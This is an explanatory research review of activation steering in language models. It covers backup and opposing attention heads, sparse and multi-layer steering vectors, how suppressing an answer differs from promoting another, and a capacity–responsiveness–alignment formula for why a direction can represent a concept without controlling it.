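Some heads worked against the steering, including one in layer 17 of the Gemma model with a strongly negative score. Cheng and colleagues multiplied this head's steering value vector by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promoted, and the top words made no sense. When the sign was reversed, the top words were about harm, so the head was removing a concept that other heads were adding. This part of the head's effect follows directly from its fixed weights and doesn't depend on a response to changes elsewhere in the model. It also grows in proportion to the steering vector, so a stronger vector would increase both the intended effect and the opposition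 to it. A researcher could block the vector at that one head, which would make the edit more selective without extending it to more heads.

Cheng and colleagues set most of a steering vector's numbers to zero, keeping those to which the output was most sensitive. Most of the steering effect survived when they removed about 85% of the numbers in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In Gemma, they could remove about 40% even when they chose the numbers at random. So a steering signal can be redundant across the dimensions of the residual stream. But a vector with fewer non-zero numbers doesn't necessarily affect fewer heads, because every later head can still read the numbers that remain.

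In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues tested how long a vector has to stay in the residual stream. They added vectors for simple language tasks, then subtracted the same vector at a later layer, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The responses of the first few layers were therefore not enough, and the effect seems to depend on many layers reading the vector. The model may instead have already cancelled part of the vector, in which case subtracting all of it would have pushed the activations in the opposite direction.

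Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, and they steered at only one layer in each model. The circuit for the haiku vector could be larger, because a frank review of a haiku has to stay frank for several sentences, while a model can signal refusal in its first few words.

### Whether steering several layers prevents compensation

In CircuitSteer, which uses sparse autoencoder features, Saadatinia and colleagues steer several layers so that later ones can't undo the edit.

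Saadatinia and colleagues examine four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B. They link a feature in one of these layers to a feature in the next if both are active on the same prompts and their directions are at least slightly similar. They then keep the 30 links most specific to the target behaviour and steer each layer with the average direction of its linked features. The search never intervenes on the model, so the links are correlations, which they present only as candidate causal connections.

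In Gemma, vectors built from 30 links reduced a toxicity score by 0.229, nearly as much as vectors built from all 179 links, which reduced it by 0.244 but made the text less natural. Vectors built from 10 links reduced it by 0.169. Each vector still reaches every later head, so these results don't show that a few heads are enough.

Steering more layers increased the reduction in toxicity much more in Gemma than in Llama. At a fixed strength per layer, going from one layer to four increased the reduction from 0.040 to 0.086 in Gemma, but only from 0.082 to 0.099 in Llama. One layer gave about 47% of the four-layer effect in Gemma and 83% in Llama. These gains may not come from preventing compensation, because steering four layers also applies about four times as much steering in total.

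Steering more than one layer to reduce sycophancy helped in Gemma but not in Llama. In Llama, a one-layer version of CircuitSteer reduced sycophancy by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full method, and kept the text closer to normal. In Gemma, the one-layer version failed the fluency limits, while the full method passed them and reduced sycophancy by 0.054.

Saadatinia and colleagues also steered the same layers with ordinary difference-in-means vectors. In Gemma, these reduced toxicity by 0.101 whether they steered one layer or four, perhaps because hardly any toxicity was left to remove. But the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, rose from 1.3 times the normal level with one layer to 6.4 times with four. Steering more layers compounded the damage, and compensation seems to have been a minor problem. CircuitSteer avoided most of that damage, so its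 main advantage may be gentler vectors. Its toxicity results for Llama are less certain, because the steered text had only about a tenth of the normal perplexity, which can be a sign of repetition.

A result from Shih and colleagues at first looks like better evidence for steering several layers. They gave models prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish, and replaced the last token's activation with its value from a prompt with correct examples. Replacing the activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the benefit of replacing it at that layer and every later one.

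But the repeated version also replaces the activation after the final layer, which determines the model's answer, so it was almost bound to succeed. The single replacement may have failed because the scrambled examples were still present at earlier tokens, where later heads could attend to them again. The model would then be recovering from the edit in a way that doesn't require backup heads. Repeating the edit at the last token is one remedy, and editing the earlier tokens might be another.

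### One connection in one task, four in another

The number of connections that carry an edit can differ greatly between two nearly identical tasks. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The two versions of the task use the same kinds of moves but update this bit by different rules.

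They then edited the residual stream at one written state, flipping the bit internally but leaving the text unchanged. The model computed its next state from the edited value 80% of the time in the first version and 91% in the second, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. To find how the edit affected the next state, they blocked 38 candidate components one at a time.

In the first version, blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, and no other component removed more than 15%. In the second version, blocking the same connection removed only 24%, which was still more than any other component removed. Blocking four connections together removed 68.7%.

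These four connections show how misleading single scores can be. The table gives the reduction in the effect, on a scale where the unblocked effect was about 0.78:

| Connection | Reduction from blocking it alone | Reduction lost by leaving it out of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
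| All four together | 0.532 | |

The layer 23 connection ranks last of the four when scored alone, but within the set only the layer 22 connection matters more. Blocking only the three with the highest single scores would have removed 0.274, about half of what blocking all four removed. That joint reduction is also larger than the sum of the separate ones (0.472), as partial redundancy would produce.

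This is good evidence for the early steps of the argument from redundancy, because testing connections one at a time badly underestimated one that helped carry the edit. But correcting the underestimate took only one more specific connection. Blocking four connections at random typically removed only 0.055.

The result doesn't translate directly into a number of heads, because each connection seems to be a whole layer's attention from one token to another, which could involve many heads. The edit also changed a value that the model had been trained to store and reuse. Shih and colleagues steered the first version with a vector built from the outputs of five heads, and that version produced the intended next state 64% of the time. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the state edit had used. An ordinary steering vector may therefore act through a different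 route, even when it gives the same answer.

### Suppressing an answer and producing another

Steering a model away from one answer is easier than steering it towards a specific alternative. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured both in Gemma-2-2B. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the output of the feed-forward blocks as a sum of a few active features.

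One of their prompts is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". To change the answer to Sacramento, they suppress features related to Dallas, Texas and Austin, and amplify features related to Oakland, California and Sacramento. As a control, they do the same with random features, matching the number of features in each layer. Each cell below gives how often the original answer disappeared, followed by how often the target answer appeared:

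| Task | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% / 31.4% | 83.4% / 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% / 6.7% | 88.1% / 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% / 23.5% | 87.4% / 0.5% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% / 4.4% | 74.4% / 0.0% |

Random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the chosen features did in three of the four tasks, but they almost never produced the target. Birardi and Paulo explain that disrupting enough of the computation is sufficient to suppress an answer, while producing a particular answer requires features that identify it. The target must score higher than every other word in the vocabulary to be produced, but the original answer is removed if any one word scores higher than it.

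This seems to contradict the two-head example, where the backup blocked suppression but not promotion, although the edits are very different. Cleanly removing one head leaves its backup working. Birardi and Paulo changed many features at once and amplified some of them twentyfold, which could overwhelm any backups or damage the components those backups depend on. Another difference is that promotion in the two-head example strengthened an answer the model already favoured.

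A drop in praise is therefore weak evidence that the haiku researcher has found the right heads, since crudely editing almost any large set of heads might cause it. A rise in specific, accurate criticism would be better evidence.

Production didn't always need more features either. Birardi and Paulo tried to make a model name Austin as the capital of each of the 49 other states. For each state, they suppressed the same large set of features whichever features they amplified. Amplifying about four features at a time from a hand-picked set worked for 38 states. Their automatic method amplified about 97 at a time and worked for 40. Amplifying the 100 most influential features worked for only six states, and amplifying the top 200 worked for one.

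The last two sets were at a disadvantage, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each of the other methods and used the best one. In an earlier version that also divided the top 200 features into labelled groups, steering succeeded for 82% of the states. Leaving out features that interfered helped. For state capitals, amplifying and suppressing all three groups of features (city, state and capital) was the best choice in only 15% of cases.

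An experiment posted on an online forum found a similar asymmetry, but it is only exploratory because it used few test questions and one training run per model. The experimenter took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice and copied in the outputs of 17 of the original model's 784 heads. Safe answers rose from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original model's 30.

Making the original model worse with a single direction was harder. Adding the direction that separated the two models reduced its safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random direction of the same size also reduced them to 12. The success with 17 heads isn't directly comparable with steering, because copying gives each head the right output for every prompt, which a fixed vector can't do.

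### Heads that represent a concept without controlling it

A head's output may reveal whether the user loves or hates a haiku, yet editing it may barely change the review. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula that separates three possible reasons. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. For a small push $v$ to the residual stream, the change in that probability is approximately

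$$\Delta P \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}} .$$

The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the stream into changes in the logits. The vector $r$ has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability.

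Capacity is how much the push changes the output in any way at all. Alignment is whether it raises the words for the concept and not others. Responsiveness depends only on the concept's current probability $q$, because for a vector of zeros and ones

$$\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{q(1-q)} .$$

This factor is 0.4 when critical words have a total probability of 0.2 and about 0.03 when their total probability is 0.001, so the same push adds roughly a thirteenth as much probability in the second case.

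Shafran and Geva tested the formula with 50 concepts in four models. They counted a factor as high in the top quarter of cases and low in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that steering towards a concept made the concept less likely.

The output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions in the residual stream, depending on the model, or about 0.7% to 1.2% of its dimensions. These directions changed with the context. A vector can therefore carry a lot of information in directions that have little effect on later layers.

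The best direction for a concept also varied with context. When Shafran and Geva applied one context's most effective direction in another, it achieved only 10% to 40% of the alignment that the second context's own best direction did, and less in early layers. Widening an edit with more fixed vectors wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the vectors still wouldn't adapt to the prompt.

Responsiveness helps explain why producing a chosen answer is hard. Birardi and Paulo could almost never produce the capitals of a few states, such as Nevada and Maine, and they suspect that the model gave those answers little probability before steering. Shafran and Geva also found that, while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. In Llama's vocabulary, that is about 3,200 tokens, enough to include many wrong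 answers as well as the right one, so this second result explains less than it first appears to.

Probes are a practical example of how a direction can represent a concept without controlling it. Shafran and Geva found that differences in means had 26% more capacity than probe directions of the same length. They then trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. The median improvement in steering was between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely on many directions that help detect a concept but do little to control it.

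Shafran and Geva studied the residual stream as a whole, so applying the formula to single heads is an inference. It is a natural one because a head's steering vector enters the stream as $W_O^h v^h$, which can replace $v$ in the formula. The heads that detected correct reasoning in Dutta and colleagues' study, or an instruction in Cai and colleagues' study, might have written in directions with little capacity or in directions that promoted the wrong words.

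The formula also partly accounts for compensation. Because $J$ includes everything later layers do, a head has low capacity if backups or counterweights cancel a small push to its output. A researcher could therefore measure the net effect of a small push to each head without first identifying what opposes it. For a large push, she would have to test the actual edit, because a backup that does not respond to a small change may respond to a large one.

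Choosing different heads can improve capacity and alignment, but not responsiveness at a given token, which is the same for every head. If the haiku researcher's model gives critical words almost no probability after "I love this haiku", that limits steering through any of the 1,024 heads. A prompt that makes criticism more plausible might then help more than steering more heads.
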